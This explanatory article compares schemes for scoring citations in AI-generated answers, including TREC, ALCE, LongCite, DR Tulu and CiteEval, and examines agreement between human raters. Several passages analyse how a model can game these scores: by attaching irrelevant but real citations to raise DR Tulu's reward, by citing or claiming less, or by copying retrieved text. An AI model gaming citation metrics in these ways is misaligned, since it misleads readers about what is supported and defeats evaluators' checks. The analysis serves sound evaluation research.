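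A rule based on relevance alone is also easy to exploit, because a system could cite the entire document for every sentence and each citation would be relevant. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average length of the cited snippets along with their relevance. GPT-4o's snippets averaged 220 tokens, about six sentences, while those of their own smaller model, LongCite-8B, averaged 85. Measuring average length helps detect long citations, but not redundant short ones, such as ten sentences that all give the same date.

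### When a better source was available

Under every rule in the table, an answer that cites only P3, the blog, has perfect precision. An entailment model and an AIS rater should both accept the blog, since neither assesses whether a source is trustworthy. Neither would need to check P5, which the system retrieved but did not cite.

Xu and colleagues built CiteEval on the principle that raters should see everything the system retrieved. They express the rating of statement i as

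rᵢ = f(Cᵢ; S, R, Q)

where Cᵢ is the statement's set of cited sources, S the full set of retrieved sources, R the answer and Q the question. An AIS rating, as Xu and colleagues present it, depends only on Cᵢ and the statement. They argue that this restriction produces errors in both directions. It overrates P3 when P5 is available. It can also underrate P1, if the system found nothing better, because a source that confirms half of a statement still helps a reader more than no source at all.

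Xu and colleagues had raters edit the citations in 1,200 answers from four models to see what the raters would do with the extra information. The raters could delete a citation or add a retrieved source, and had to give one of three reasons for each kind of edit. They then gave the original citations an overall rating. They skipped any statement that did not come from the retrieved sources, such as a sentence that repeated the question. The percentages below are shares of all decisions, including decisions to leave a citation alone.

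| Decision | Reason | Share | Eiffel Tower example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete as misleading | the source is irrelevant | 6.9% | delete P4 from P1, P2, P4 |
| Delete as substandard | another source is more helpful | 1.3% | delete P3 when P5 is available |
| Delete as redundant | other citations give enough evidence | 4.5% | delete P1 from P1, P5 |
| Add for evidence | part of the statement lacks a source | 11.3% | add P2 to P1 |
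| Add as refinement | the new source replaces a substandard one | 1.4% | add P5 in place of P3 |
| Add for credibility | the evidence suffices, but more would strengthen it | 6.7% | add P2 to P5 |
| Keep | the citation needs no change | 67.8% | keep P1 and P2 |

Raters deleted about one in six of the citations that the models had supplied (deletions made up 12.7% of the decisions and kept citations 67.8%). More than half of these deletions were for irrelevance. The least common reason, at about a tenth of deletions, was that the citation was substandard, which is also the fault that most distinguishes CiteEval from earlier schemes.

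A third of the questions came with passages taken only from Wikipedia, where one passage is seldom much more trustworthy than another. Substandard citations may be more common when a system searches the open web, because it will more often have to choose between an official page and a blog.

The most common edit was to add missing evidence, but this didn't always mean that the model had omitted an available source. Raters could also add a citation numbered 0 to mark a fact that appeared in none of the retrieved passages. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes two kinds of network equipment, a hub and a switch, but the best available source supports only the part about the hub. Xu and colleagues argue that such a sentence can never receive the top rating, because citing the source may lead readers to trust the part about the switch too, while leaving it out makes the part about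 the hub appear to have no evidence.

Because CiteEval rates each citation against all the retrieved sources, the same citation can be good in one answer and bad in another. P3 is substandard only because the search also returned P5. If a worse search program had found the blog but missed the official site, the citation to the blog would be rated good, even though readers would get the same evidence. CiteEval therefore measures how well a system chose from the sources it retrieved, which is more useful for improving the model that writes the answer than for comparing whole products.

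Raters also have to use their best judgment about which source is "more helpful", beyond the credibility and informativeness mentioned in the guidelines. The choice between P3 and P5 is easy for the height of the Eiffel Tower. It would be harder if a named structural engineer had written the blog, or if the statement were about whether the tower is worth the ticket price, a question in which the official site has an interest.

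### Corroboration and brevity

CiteEval's definitions allow two of its reasons for editing citations to justify opposite edits. Suppose an answer cites only P5, the official site, which covers the whole statement. A rater may add P2, the engineering database, for credibility. But if the answer had cited both from the start, the rater could have deleted P2 as redundant, because P5 already gives the height.

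The guidelines reduce the problem but don't solve it. Raters should make as few edits as possible, which favours leaving either version alone, and a statement should usually end up with no more than three citations. In practice, the raters apparently minded a missing source more than a surplus one. They added a source for credibility about one and a half times as often as they deleted one for redundancy. Xu and colleagues also estimated that additions lowered the overall rating more than the corresponding deletions did.

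That preference makes sense because a second source can protect the reader from an error in the first and gives them somewhere to go if a link fails. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models and could not load about 6% of the pages cited by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a drug dose, a reader might reasonably want two sources even if each gives the full answer.

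But a second source corroborates the first only if the two are independent. If the blogger copied the tower's height from the official site, P3 appears to confirm P5 but adds no evidence. None of these precision rules tests for independence. An entailment model would classify both texts as supporting the statement, and the text alone usually won't show where the blogger got the number.

Using fewer citations saves readers time, because each one is another page to check. A doctor who has to approve a note before it goes into a patient's file, for example, needs to find the relevant line of the conversation quickly. The experiment by Ding and colleagues showed that few readers check citations at all, so extra links may reassure people without informing them. ALCE allows at most three citations per statement because more usually did not help.

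ALCE's compromise gives less credit to corroborating sources than its stated purpose suggests. If an answer cites P1, P2 and P5, the museum page and the engineering database each confirm part of what the official site says, which many readers would find the most reassuring kind of confirmation. Under ALCE, both count as irrelevant and the set scores 1/3. A redundant source gets credit only if it covers the whole statement, which becomes less likely as statements get longer. In medicine, a specialized trial that confirms one half of a sentence would lose credit if the answer also cited a review article covering both halves.

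Dividing the statement into claims removes much of this unfairness, because P1 then counts, like P5, as a full source for the date. It also helps to count irrelevant and redundant citations separately, because a single precision score cannot show how many there are of each. An irrelevant citation is a mistake on any subject, but the right amount of redundancy depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how much the reader is willing to check.

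### What counts as relevant

Under the rules so far, a source is relevant if it contributes to the evidence, but some schemes set a weaker standard. Onweller and colleagues have an LLM judge read up to 5,000 characters of a page and answer yes or no to whether it deals with the same topic as the statement. A separate test, Fact Check, measures whether the page supports the statement's particular facts, numbers and dates. A page fails this test if it contradicts or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

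P4 is relevant under both this definition and BioGen's because it is about the Eiffel Tower. It would fail only Fact Check. The relevance measure can detect links to entirely unrelated pages, but a high score is very weak evidence that a linked page contains the claimed facts.

Onweller and colleagues' method of pairing citations with sentences widens the gap between the Fact Check and relevance results. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation. Models often do use one citation for several sentences. But if a citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones can fail Fact Check and still pass the relevance test, since a passage usually stays on one topic.

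In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) treat relevance as a matter of degree. Their system, FullCite, attaches a document's name and a snippet of its text to each claim. GPT-5.4 and two of the researchers then rated citations from 1 to 5 on whether they support the claim and whether they are relevant to it. Scores of 1 and 2 count as no support or relevance, 3 as partial, and 4 and 5 as full.

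The rubric for the second question doesn't match the question's wording. A snippet earns 1 if it has nothing to do with the user's question and 5 if it answers that question directly, regardless of the claim it is cited for. Suppose a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the answer adds that a Paris company built it, citing a snippet that fully supports this claim. The snippet is highly relevant by the second question's wording, but it might earn a 2 under the rubric because it hardly helps answer the user's question.

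Yeginbergen and colleagues found that the average relevance score was slightly lower than the average support score. If relevance were simply a weaker form of support, any citation that supported a claim would also be relevant to it, and relevance should score at least as high. The result suggests that the rubric had some influence on the ratings. It makes sense if raters were partly judging whether the claim belonged in the answer, which is useful to know but is not a fault in the citation.

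The support scale also oddly gives a snippet 4 instead of 5 if it contains points that the claim does not mention. P5, which also names the builder, would lose a mark for this. Both grades count as full support, so this does not change the summary results.

Lawyers need a stricter idea of relevance, since a case on the right subject may establish nothing about the point in dispute. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, rate citations in Chinese legal research reports on three questions:

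- Existence: can a rater find the law, case or judgment that the report cites?
- Fidelity: does the report describe it accurately, including its conditions and exceptions?
- Applicability: does it support the particular claim for which the report cites it?

A source can share a topic with a claim, or support a narrower claim, and still not be applicable. Suppose a real statute lets tenants end a lease if a flood makes the home uninhabitable. A report describes the statute correctly but then cites it for the claim that tenants may leave whenever repairs are late. That citation is not applicable, though it would pass a test that checked only for a shared topic.

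Applicability is close to what other schemes call support. Rating fidelity separately is useful because a report can misstate a source in one clause and rely on the misstatement in the next. A rater who compared only the conclusion with the source would see an error but not know whether the system had misread the law or applied it too broadly.

Li and colleagues multiply the three scores for each citation and average the products into a Trust score:

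Trust = (1/N) Σ EᵢFᵢAᵢ

If the statute in the lease example scores 1 for existence, 1 for fidelity and 0 for applicability, multiplying the scores gives 0. Averaging them would give 0.67, which is too high for a citation that doesn't support the claim. Multiplication suits legal citations because a single failure can make one worthless.

The Trust score covers only the citations in a report, and a report with none receives 1. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how much legal authority a report supplies. They call this measure Support, although it does not account for whether the report uses each source properly. Farui, a legal product, had the highest Trust score of seven systems, 0.913, but a Support score of only 0.030. Reports without citations may have raised its Trust score. Qwen_DR, a research agent, had the highest Support score, 0.402, and the lowest Trust score, 0.716.

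Li and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they let a single model search for court cases as well as statutes. The model found more authorities, and its Support score rose from 0.343 to 0.486, but it used them less reliably. Its Trust score fell from 0.795 to 0.743, with lower averages for existence, fidelity and applicability.

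## How is the attribution of a whole answer scored?

Two answers with equally good citations can get very different scores if one of them has several sentences with no citation. Whether the uncited sentences should lower the score depends partly on whether they needed a source.

### Which statements need a citation?

Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because systems make mistakes and what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Their raters exclude only a few kinds of sentence, such as a system's remarks about itself and questions to the user. WebGPT's judges, by contrast, accepted common knowledge without a reference.

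ALCE scores every sentence in an answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence like "I'm happy to help" doesn't need a source, but they found that almost all the sentences models write do need one.

Some sentences are harder to classify. Thakur and colleagues give a sample answer on how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. It opens with an uncited sentence saying her age has significantly influenced them, and ends with another about how maturity has helped her. The opening sentence previews the rest of the answer, much of which is cited, so a reader might reasonably not want a citation for it, even though it makes a factual claim.

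Xu and colleagues classify each statement by where its content came from. The shares below are from the 1,200 answers that their raters edited.

| Origin of the statement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources, in whole or in part | 87.0% | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall" |
| The user's question | 0.6% | "Sounds can seem very loud as people fall asleep", when the user asked why this happens |
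| Earlier sentences in the answer | 9.3% | a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling |
| The model's own knowledge | 3.1% | the chemical formula of phenol, when the sources give only its molar mass |

Raters judge only the statements that come from the retrieved sources, so the other 13% don't affect the score. The excluded statements include replies such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents", which count as coming from earlier sentences. Under ALCE, however, an answer consisting only of that reply would have a recall of 0.

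A closing summary needs no citation if it follows entirely from earlier parts of the answer. An opening summary isn't exempt, because its support comes later, so the opening sentence about Swift needs a citation if a retrieved passage supports any part of it. This distinction makes sense given that a model writes one word after another, but a reader can check either kind of summary against the rest of the answer.

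The exemption for the model's own knowledge is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues argue that the model could not have cited anything for such a statement, since no retrieved source contains it. That is a fair reason not to penalize the model, but readers most need to check the facts that have no source. Raters skip these statements even if the model did attach a citation, so an invented fact with a false citation doesn't lower the answer's score. Only 3.1% of statements were exempt, which can't have changed the averages much, but the models had been told to use only the passages provided. The exemption would matter more for a system that often relies on its own knowledge.

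Half-supported sentences count as coming from the retrieved sources, so raters rate them, though never with a 5. Oddly, this means an answer can score lower with a half-supported sentence than with a wholly invented one, which raters skip. For example, if an answer has one perfectly cited sentence rated 5 and one half-supported sentence rated 3, its average is 4. If the model had invented the whole second sentence, the average would have been 5.

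### What an uncited sentence costs

Under TREC's rules, a sentence with no citation gets the same grade as one that cites a completely irrelevant passage. Graders don't have to decide which sentences require a source, and a system can't avoid a penalty by leaving its doubtful claims uncited. But the rule also penalizes greetings, transitions and restated questions. Upadhyay and colleagues kept it for the 2025 round.

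Zhang and colleagues thought it too harsh for LongCite to give every uncited sentence a recall of 0, because most answers contain "functional sentences", such as "The proposed method has the following advantages:". GPT-4o therefore reads each uncited sentence along with the question and the whole answer. The sentence gets a recall of 1 if GPT-4o judges it to be an opening, a transition, or a summary of or inference from earlier text, and 0 otherwise.

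Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, use a similar test to train a model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes long reports with citations. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The citation score is used as a reward, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in it. To compute this score, a program first extracts the claims from an answer. An LLM judge then decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation. The claim's recall is 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.

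Giving full marks to sentences that don't need citations can produce a different score from leaving them out. Suppose an answer makes two claims that need sources but supports only one with a citation, so its recall is 0.5. If six uncited transitions and summaries are added, LongCite's recall rises to 7/8, or 0.875, because each addition counts as a success. TREC's recall falls to 1/8, or 0.125, if the cited claim has full support. CiteEval's score doesn't change if the new sentences are all exempt. Xu and colleagues object that LongCite's method overrates long answers with many sentences that don't need citations.

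The table shows how much each kind of sentence adds to an answer's recall, or to the closest equivalent.

| Sentence | TREC | ALCE | LongCite | DR Tulu | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited closing summary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Uncited fact that a retrieved source supports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited fact from the model's memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | left out |
| Half-supported sentence with the best available citation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 1 |

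The values for LongCite and DR Tulu apply if the LLM judge recognizes the summary as a summary and decides that the two facts need citations.

### Recall, precision and F1

The basic formulas are:

recall = sum of the statements' scores / number of statements

precision = number of good citations / number of citations

Liu and colleagues score each statement 1 if its citations together fully support it and 0 otherwise, as do Gao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also allow 0.5 for partial support. In the denominator of recall, Liu and colleagues count only the statements that need a source, while the other two schemes count every statement. Whether a citation counts as good depends on the scheme's precision rule.

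Both Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores into one, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. A system that leaves most of its statements uncited therefore can't make up for it with a few well-chosen citations.

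The overall F1 for a set of answers depends on whether researchers calculate F1 before or after averaging. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the average F1 is 0.33. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.6 for both, and so an F1 of 0.6. LongCite calculates F1 for each answer and then averages. This is why GPT-4o had an average F1 of 46.7 on one of LongCite's test sets, with an average precision of 53.5 and an average recall of 46.7. Calculating F1 from those two averages would have given 49.9.

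### TREC's weighted scores

TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. It then divides the same sum by two different numbers:

weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences

Judges read only the first citation of each sentence, so the number of citations judged equals the number of sentences that have one. For any answer with at least one citation, weighted recall is therefore weighted precision multiplied by the share of sentences with a citation. The two scores are identical if every sentence has a citation, which was the case for nearly half of the 45 runs (sets of answers, each submitted by a team) that Thakur and colleagues evaluated.

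As the track applied weighted precision, citations after the first did not lower the score, because judges did not read every citation. Thakur and colleagues describe the measure as a penalty for citing too much, which it would be if judges read them all.

Weighted recall penalizes missing citations, which can change a system's ranking a lot. One of the organizers' baselines, which used GPT-4o and wrote about 14 sentences per answer, ranked 8th by precision and 27th by recall. Based on human judges' ratings, its precision was 0.654 and its recall was 0.401, which suggests that roughly 60% of its sentences had citations. In the 2025 round, a run called grilllab-gpt45-gen also had much lower recall (0.307) than precision (0.514).

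### CiteEval's ratings and scenarios

CiteEval has no separate precision and recall. Raters give each statement's citations a single rating from 1 to 5, which covers missing, unnecessary and misleading citations together. In shortened form, the guidelines are:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5, excellent | The citations fully support the sentence, with none missing, unnecessary or misleading. |
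| 4, good | The citations mostly support the sentence. One that might be relevant is missing, or one is slightly unnecessary. |
| 3, fair | One or a few citations are noticeably missing, or several are unnecessary or inaccurate. |
| 2, poor | Missing citations leave central claims unsupported, or bad citations seriously undermine the sentence. |
| 1, unacceptable | The sentence has no support from citations, or all its citations are inaccurate, irrelevant or misleading. |

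Raters gave 62.0% of statements a 5, 16.9% a 4 and 10.3% a 1, but only 2.1% a 2. Scores of 1 may have been more common than 2s partly because an uncited sentence that needed a source has no support from citations and so gets a 1.

An answer's score is the average rating of its rated statements. Xu and colleagues' automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, also converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If the five ratings are evenly spaced, a rating r becomes (r − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

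Xu and colleagues calculate this average for two scenarios. Full includes every statement that needs a citation, whether or not it has one, while Cited leaves out the uncited statements. They added Cited because users who see only the cited sources may concentrate on the sentences that have citations. But users can also see that a sentence has no citation, and may want one, so Cited describes only part of their experience.

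### DR Tulu's reward

Shao and colleagues calculate an F1 for each claim instead of each answer. An LLM judge reads all of a claim's cited snippets together and gives two scores. The recall, r, is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. The precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. An uncited claim automatically has a precision of 1. The formulas are:

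f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0

reward = 0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of cited source IDs that exist)

The model cites each snippet by its ID, and it can make up an ID. The second part of the reward discourages this. It is 0 if the answer has no citations.

The precision score p has almost no influence on f. If the snippets give no support, r is 0 and f is 0 whatever p is. If they give at least partial support, they must also be relevant, so p should be 1. In that case f is 1 for full support and 0.67 for partial support, so a claim with half its content unsupported scores 0.67, compared with 0.5 under TREC and LongCite.

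### One answer under five schemes

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is. The system retrieves P1 to P5 and writes four sentences:

1. "You asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is." (no citation)
2. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall." (cites P1 and P2)
3. "It was built for a fair in Paris." (cites P4)
4. "Gustave Eiffel's company built it." (no citation)

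P4 was an irrelevant citation for the date and height, but it fully supports the sentence about the fair. P5, the official site, names the builder, so the system could have cited it for the last sentence. The table treats each sentence as one claim and assumes that every rater takes "it" to mean the tower. That isn't certain for ALCE, because its entailment model is given each sentence without the rest of the answer.

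| Sentence | TREC | ALCE | LongCite | DR Tulu | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Date and height | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Builder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In TREC's scoring, the judge sees only P1 for the date and height and grades it as partial support. Precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375.

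ALCE combines P1 and P2, so two of the four sentences have full support and recall is 0.5. All three citations count as good, so precision is 1.0 and F1 is 0.67. LongCite has the same precision, but it gives full marks to the opening sentence, which restates the question, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, raters would probably remove that sentence because it contains no claim about the external world. Recall would then be 2/3 and F1 0.8. The three schemes agree about the citations, and their F1 values differ only because they treat the restated question differently.

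DR Tulu's average f is 3/4 and all three cited IDs exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85.

Suppose CiteEval's raters give the date and height a 4 because adding the official site would have helped. They give the fair a 5 and the builder a 1. These ratings convert to 0.75, 1 and 0, so the Full score is (0.75 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.58. The Cited score leaves out the builder and is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

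The Full score also depends on what the system retrieved. If it had not retrieved P5, the builder's name would have come from the model's own knowledge, so raters would have skipped that sentence. They would also have given the date and height a 5, since there would have been no official site to add. The Full score would have risen from about 0.58 to 1.0, although the reader would have seen the same text and citations.

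### When the scenario changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues scored twelve models on 3,000 questions using CiteEval-Auto, which has GPT-4o classify and rate the statements. The models are long out of date, but the results show how much the choice of scenario matters.

| Model | Full | Cited | Sentences per answer | Share of sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.898 | 0.949 | 2.0 | 19.7% |
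| Llama-3-70b | 0.909 | 0.926 | 1.9 | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.724 | 0.839 | 1.4 | 22.3% |
| LongCite-8B | 0.559 | 0.846 | 8.7 | 45.2% |

GPT-4o ranks first of the twelve models in the Cited scenario, but Llama-3-70b ranks above it in the Full scenario. GPT-4o's citations were slightly better where it provided them, but it left more sentences uncited. The gap is small in both scenarios, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

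Most of GPT-4o's uncited sentences probably needed no citation. If they had all needed one and scored 0, its Full score would have been closer to 0.76 than to 0.898. The share of uncited sentences is therefore a poor substitute for a score that accounts for whether a sentence needs a citation.

The score of LongCite-8B, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained to cite long documents, falls by 0.287 from the Cited scenario to the Full scenario, compared with 0.051 for GPT-4o. The model ranks eighth in the Cited scenario, just ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, and last in the Full scenario.

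Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite order on their own benchmark, where LongCite-8B had an average F1 of 72.0 and GPT-4o 65.6. Xu and colleagues suggest that the full marks for functional sentences may have helped LongCite-8B. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o is also well ahead in the Cited scenario, which leaves out all uncited sentences. The tasks also differed, since Zhang and colleagues tested the models on long documents and Xu and colleagues gave them ten short passages.

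Xu and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to have a higher share of uncited sentences, with a correlation of 0.679 across combinations of models and question sets. They used this to explain why GPT-4o fell behind Llama-3-70b, but GPT-4o's answers were only about a tenth of a sentence longer on average. Length is a more convincing explanation for LongCite-8B's results.

### What each score rewards

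A developer can change the Eiffel Tower answer in several ways to try to raise its score, but not all of them help the reader. The table shows three. The figures for TREC and ALCE are precision followed by recall, and those for CiteEval are Full followed by Cited.

| Version of the answer | TREC | ALCE | DR Tulu | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75, 0.375 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.58, 0.875 |
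| Cites only P4, for the fair | 1.0, 0.25 | 1.0, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33, 1.0 |
| Cites all five sources for every sentence except the restated question | 1.0, 0.75 | 0.27, 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Omits the two uncited sentences | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875, 0.875 |

A system can score higher on precision and in the Cited scenario by citing less. Deleting P1 and P2 leaves the date and height without a source, but it raises TREC's precision from 0.75 to 1.0 and the Cited score from 0.875 to 1.0. A system that cited only when it was certain would do very well on these measures. Recall and the Full score fall when citations are deleted, so a report that gives only precision or the Cited score leaves out that drop.

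TREC's scores and DR Tulu's reward do little to discourage excessive citation. The third version attaches five sources to each of three sentences, and most are useless for the sentence they're attached to. TREC's precision is still perfect if the best source comes first for each sentence. DR Tulu's reward is also perfect if the extra text doesn't affect the judge's verdict, because the judge reads each claim's snippets together and the useful one makes the whole set relevant. If we ignore ALCE's limit of three citations per sentence, its precision drops to 0.27 because only 4 of the 15 citations count. The CiteEval figure assumes that raters give each sentence a 3 for having several unnecessary citations.

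DR Tulu's reward can be higher for bad citations than for none. If the original answer had no citations, its reward would be 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, all of it from the restated question. If the model attached real but irrelevant snippets to the other three sentences, their support would still be 0, but the reward would rise to 0.55 because the cited IDs exist. The irrelevant citations are arguably worse for a reader than none, since they make unsupported claims look supported.

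Shao and colleagues don't rely on this reward alone. During training, another model compares the answers and writes new criteria for scoring them, including penalties for bad habits. Such penalties can suppress copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark of scientific questions that measures citation quality among other things. The citation reward was only one of several, so the increase doesn't establish how much that reward contributed.

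Omitting the uncited sentences improves or preserves every score in the table. The reader loses nothing when the restated question is dropped, but does lose the builder's name, which was correct and which the official site would have supported. None of these formulas counts what an answer leaves out, so the easiest way to get a high score is often to make fewer claims.

Short answers didn't guarantee a high score in the 2024 TREC results. The run with the highest precision and recall, 0.793 for both, had about five sentences per answer, but the runner-up, with 0.777 for both, had more than 13, each with a citation. Several runs with very short answers were near the bottom.

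A system can also get a high citation score by copying. Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts, returning either the whole top search result or just its first two sentences, and citing that passage. Both had almost perfect citation scores but did worse on ALCE's other measures. The whole passage scores poorly for fluency because it is unnaturally long for an answer, and the first two sentences leave out too much of the correct answer.

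In a 2025 study by Upadhyay and colleagues, assessors measured support and how many of the essential facts each answer contained. The run with the highest support score, 0.84, fully covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share of the 20 runs that assessors checked entirely by hand. Its name, no-llm-refined, suggests that it took its text from the passages without using a language model. The run that covered the most essential facts, 39%, had a support score of 0.36. Some runs did badly on both measures, so the trade-off isn't exact, but choosing a system by its support score alone would have meant choosing the one with the least complete answers.

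## How consistently do people rate citations?

The Eiffel Tower answer gets a CiteEval score of 0.58 if raters give the sentence about the date and height a 4, but 0.67 if they give it a 5. A score's reliability therefore depends partly on how often two people would give the same rating.

### Agreement in four studies

To test their standard, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India. Five raters judged each item in the standard's two stages. The percentages below are the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer.

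| Type of text | Understandable without the source | Fully supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a conversation | 96%, alpha 0.91 | 89%, alpha 0.76 |
| Replies based on a sentence from Wikipedia | 93%, alpha 0.60 | 88%, alpha 0.79 |
| News summaries | 80%, alpha 0.46 | 89%, alpha 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables | 95%, alpha 0.84 | 92%, alpha 0.74 |

Raters agreed least on news summaries, perhaps because the summaries are much longer than the other texts. Summaries also took the longest to rate. By the end of the project, raters spent an average of 264 seconds on a summary and 73 seconds on a conversational answer.

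Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries, settling their differences by discussion. The trained raters agreed with these experts on support 78% of the time for answers and 86% for summaries, less often than they agreed with each other. On whether the summaries were understandable, alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. For example, the raters accepted as clear a summary that included "it's an advert from cosmetics giant revlon" without identifying "it", but the experts did not.

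People who learn a task together can evidently agree on a more lenient reading of the guidelines than intended. An internal audit is unlikely to reveal this. A project lead from the raters' own team checked a sample of the conversational judgments and approved 99% of them.

Liu and colleagues hired 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Candidates read the guidelines and rated five sample answers, and only those who did well could continue. One person rated each answer in the main study, but to measure agreement, the researchers had three people rate each of 250 answers. Pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on how well a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether several citations together supported it fully. They agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a statement needed a citation, but this question was easier because nearly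 every statement needed one, and the software automatically marked any statement that already had a citation as needing one.

Liu and colleagues also compared individual ratings with the majority verdict and report a score of about 91 out of 100. This is practically the same result as the 82% agreement between pairs of raters. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question about many statements, agree unanimously on 73.3% of them and split two to one on the rest. Two raters then agree on average 0.733 + 0.267/3 = 82.2% of the time, and an individual matches the majority on average 0.733 + 0.267 × 2/3 = 91.1% of the time. Put more plainly, one of the three raters dissented on more than a quarter of the statements.

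These agreement figures are not corrected for chance. Kappa, which makes that correction, would be 0.64 for 82.2% agreement if half of the verdicts were positive, and 0.44 if four fifths were.

Xu and colleagues hired professional annotators through a contractor to rate the 1,200 answers in CiteEval's benchmark. They first ran three pilot rounds to find ambiguities in the guidelines. Three annotators then worked on each answer independently. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.980 on where a statement's content came from and 0.774 on the 1-to-5 rating.

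The first of those alphas, 0.980, is remarkably high for a question that may require a rater to read ten passages before concluding that none of them contains a fact. Raters assigned 87% of statements to one category, so chance agreement was high, and an alpha of 0.980 means that a pair of raters differed on only about one statement in 200. A team of linguists and scientists audited and finalized the annotations, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether they calculated alpha before or after this. If it was after, the figure overstates how well the original raters agreed.

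An alpha of 0.774 for the ratings is good, but very different kinds of disagreement can produce it. If alpha weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, as is common for numerical scales, this value and the distribution of ratings fit at least two patterns. About 5% of pairs could have split between a 1 and a 5 while the rest agreed exactly, or a much larger share could have differed by a grade or two. The first pattern would worry a developer more.

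Yeginbergen and colleagues had two members of their team independently rate 50 of FullCite's citations from 1 to 5. Most disagreements were between adjacent grades, typically a 1 and a 2. A 1 means the snippet doesn't support the claim at all, while a 2 means the rater can see why the system chose the snippet but can't say for sure that it supports the claim.

They therefore measured both exact agreement and agreement within one point. Agreement within one point is a generous measure, since two people choosing grades at random on a five-point scale would reach it 52% of the time. Merging the grades into three levels is more useful here. Grades 1 and 2 both become "no support", which removes the most common disagreement, although 3 and 4 still fall on different levels.

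### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The alpha for CiteEval's raters (0.774) can't be compared directly with the alpha for the people who judged news summaries for Rashkin and colleagues (0.69), because the two groups used different scales for different tasks. Even within a single study, the balance of labels can give the raters who agree more often a lower alpha. Raters agreed about support more often for table descriptions than for Wikipedia-based replies (92% and 88%), but their alpha was lower for the table descriptions (0.74 and 0.79). Nearly nine in ten table descriptions were attributable, compared with fewer than half of the replies, so chance agreement was much higher for the table descriptions.

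Two more recent studies show how large this effect can be, with similar rates of agreement but very different kappas. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether language models can back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Two people rated 70 pairs of claims and quotations on a three-level scale and agreed on 91.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. *SimInter* (2026) concerns simulated users for testing recommendation systems. Three people judged 105 claims against evidence. When the researchers reduced the labels to at least partly supported or not supported, pairs of raters agreed on 88.6% to 93.3% of the claims, but kappa was only 0.11 to 0.37.

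The raters in the second study were not necessarily worse. *Verifiable by Construction* used a sample with 30 pairs that an LLM judge had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. In *SimInter*, about 94% of the judgments were positive, so raters had very few chances to agree on a negative one. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for building and testing retrieval-augmented systems, reports an extreme case. Two people disagreed about one statement out of 30, but kappa was 0 because one of them had marked every statement as supported.

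Some researchers avoid this problem with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes much less chance agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. But AC1 can be very high even if raters rarely agree on which citations are bad. The simplest solution is to publish the full table of how often each pair of labels occurred, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

The number of levels in the rating scale also affects agreement. In *SimInter*, 32% of comparisons between two raters were split between "supported" and "partially supported", and merging the two labels removed all of those disagreements. FullCite's raters also had two advantages over Liu and colleagues' raters. They had helped to design the system, and they had only a snippet to read, which left fewer chances to miss something than searching a whole web page.

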